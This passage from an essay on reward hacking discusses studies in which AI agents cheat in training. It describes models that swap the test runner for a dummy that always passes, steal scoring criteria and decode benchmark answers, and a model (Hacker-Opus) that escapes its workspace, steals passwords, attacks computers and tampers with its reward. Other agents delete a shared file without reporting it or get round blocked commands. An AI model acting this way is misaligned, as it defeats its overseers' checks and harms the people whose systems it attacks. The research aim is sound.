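Turner later withdrew one of the arguments from 2022, which assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals, as children make friends before they hear about dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning and AI systems that cheat before anyone starts to reward it, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner now considers it more likely than before that an agent will seek reward for its own sake, but still predicts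 that ordinary training won't produce one that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task. On this view, an agent that copies the expected answers has found an unintended way to pass, and we need more evidence to say that it cares about the reward number.

### What the model brings to its training

Training multiplies the influence of patterns that already exist, so each pattern's initial share of influence can matter as much as the rewards. The behavioural selection model compares these initial shares to the prior odds in Bayes' rule.

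A model gets some of its starting tendencies from pretraining, when it learns to predict text. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat but contained no examples of it cheating (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). This could make the models cheat more or less, depending on the documents. A model may therefore begin reinforcement learning already inclined to behave the way it has read that AI systems behave.

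Simplicity probably favours general motives. A network may need fewer parameters to store "get reward" than a separate aim for every kind of task. A general motive also applies to unfamiliar tasks, where a set of separate aims may include none that fits. Speed favours narrow habits, because an agent can act on them at once. An agent that wants paperclips has to work out, at least at first, that passing today's tests will help it make paperclips later.

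Another argument is that an agent could have any of a vast range of long-term goals, nearly all of which would give it a reason to do well in training. Even if each goal is unlikely, the chance that the agent has one of them might not be small. Nobody knows how to weigh this argument against those based on speed or simplicity. If a developer uses only a few ways of awarding points, an agent with a separate aim for each could do almost as well as any other, so researchers have to train some agents and examine which goals they develop.

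### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat in training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise it in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The Anthropic team gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways its rewards had not covered. In tests, it sabotaged work, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its trainers' aims.

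Three remedies worked. The researchers could prevent the cheating, give the model more varied safety training, or tell it during training that cheating was allowed. The third is known as inoculation prompting. If cheating is forbidden but still rewarded, training strengthens whatever makes the model ignore its instructions. Allowing cheating reduces this effect because the model can then cheat without disobeying.

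Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result with two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the models on coding tasks with many kinds of loophole and gave them no documents about cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. In one environment, the models replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. This worked across tasks that checked the code in different ways, which the researchers had thought no single trick could do.

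Yet the two models showed essentially no wider misbehaviour, even on the tests MacDiarmid's team had used. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce some by reversing the inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling a model that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. It cheated less for a while, then went back to cheating as before, apparently without ever mentioning the instruction. Its other behaviour got no worse.

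The cheating only partly carried over to new tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov built one task to see whether a model would take more processors than it was allowed, but the model instead did long calculations before the timer started. In a maze task, a model could have searched the computer for the file that calculated its reward. It exploited the file the few times it looked, but usually it didn't look. The models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped.

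An agent with a strong general desire for reward would probably have searched harder. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their models had learned a toolkit of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, which is close to the patchwork in the selection model. They acknowledged that longer or more varied training might have produced something more general. The UK AI Security Institute had also repeated the Anthropic study on publicly available models, which cheated consistently but misbehaved more widely only some of the time.

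Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found something more like a single motive in a larger model. They trained a version of Claude, called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its permitted workspace, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score.

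In one simulation, Hacker-Opus received notes from an earlier agent that had considered planting a harmful file on a public website and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared to be real and attacked it anyway. A habit of continuing whatever their notes described may explain some of the attacks by other models in the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, but it can't explain this one, because the earlier agent had stopped. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively concluded that cheating in training is a plausible contributor to recent security incidents.

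When no grader was apparent, Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the task at hand. A distant goal would explain this pattern poorly, because an agent biding its time would have had good reason not to attack anyone in a test. Wanting a high score on the current task explains both the attacks and the good behaviour. This pattern is also the clearest evidence yet against Turner's expectation, although a willingness to tamper with reward doesn't show that the model would reliably choose reward over finishing its task.

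The two teams used different models, tasks and amounts of training, so we can't tell which difference explains their results. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that documents about cheating may have led MacDiarmid's model to treat all cheating as a single trait that belongs to a bad character. That explanation wouldn't apply to an agent that discovers its tricks one by one. Whatever the reason, knowing that a developer rewarded cheating isn't enough to predict whether an agent will acquire a set of tricks, a desire for high scores or a generally worse character.

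### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Most developers try to keep cheating out of their training, but their success varies widely. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

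| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. For Opus 5.5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place relative to its neighbours means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for such uncertainty to explain.

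Gray Swan also counts behavior other than passing tests by trickery as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This looks more like indifference to everything except the stated task than a desire to fool a scorer. A single cheating rate can therefore include behavior with different motives, so two models with the same rate might need different remedies.

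Reinforcement learning does seem to increase cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more than its close relative DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also went through reinforcement learning, which suggests that the choice of training tasks and rewards matters as well.

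The same model can look honest or dishonest depending on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. The agent used elaborate methods to steal the scoring criteria from the testing software. Few people would guess that figure from using the model for everyday programming.

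Other agents' behavior can matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

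Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect also persisted when Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. No one retrained the models between these steps. The behavioural selection model in its basic form covers only what training strengthens, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that it leaves out much of what AI systems may pick up after release from each other or from their own reflection.

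### Does "it wants to pass the tests" predict more than "passing was rewarded"?

"Passing was rewarded" describes an agent's history, and by itself suggests that the agent will keep doing the kinds of things that used to work. "It wants to pass the tests" also implies that if someone closes one route to a passing score, the agent will look for another.

Some agents look for other ways to get a result. According to MIRI, when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them. Someone who thought the model wanted to get the answers right by any available means could have predicted this, but they would have had little reason to expect it from knowing only that the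 model had earned points for correct answers.

Ascribing a goal to Hacker-Opus is even more useful, provided we specify the situations in which the goal applies. "It wants a high score from whatever is grading it" predicts break-ins, theft and flattery of the grader, as well as ordinary good conduct when there is no grader. A list of the cheats that Hacker-Opus learned in training would predict much less.

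The same description would mislead an observer of Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which often gave up after one trick. A more accurate description is that they know many ways to cheat and will try an easy one. The original description would be even more misleading for GPT-6.2 Astra if it led someone to expect cheating, since Astra did the job without cheating in more than 99% of Gray Swan's runs. Yet its developer almost certainly rewarded it for passing tests too. An observer therefore can't distinguish Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash by training history alone, and has to use each model's behaviour to decide which goal, if any, to ascribe to it.

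A programmer could start by giving an agent a test that contradicts the written instructions and an easy way to report the problem. An agent that wants correct code should follow the instructions and report the faulty test, while one that wants to pass should satisfy the test without reporting it. If the programmer then locks the test file and the agent starts looking for another way to change the result, the fact that training rewarded passing is no longer the most useful thing to know about the agent.
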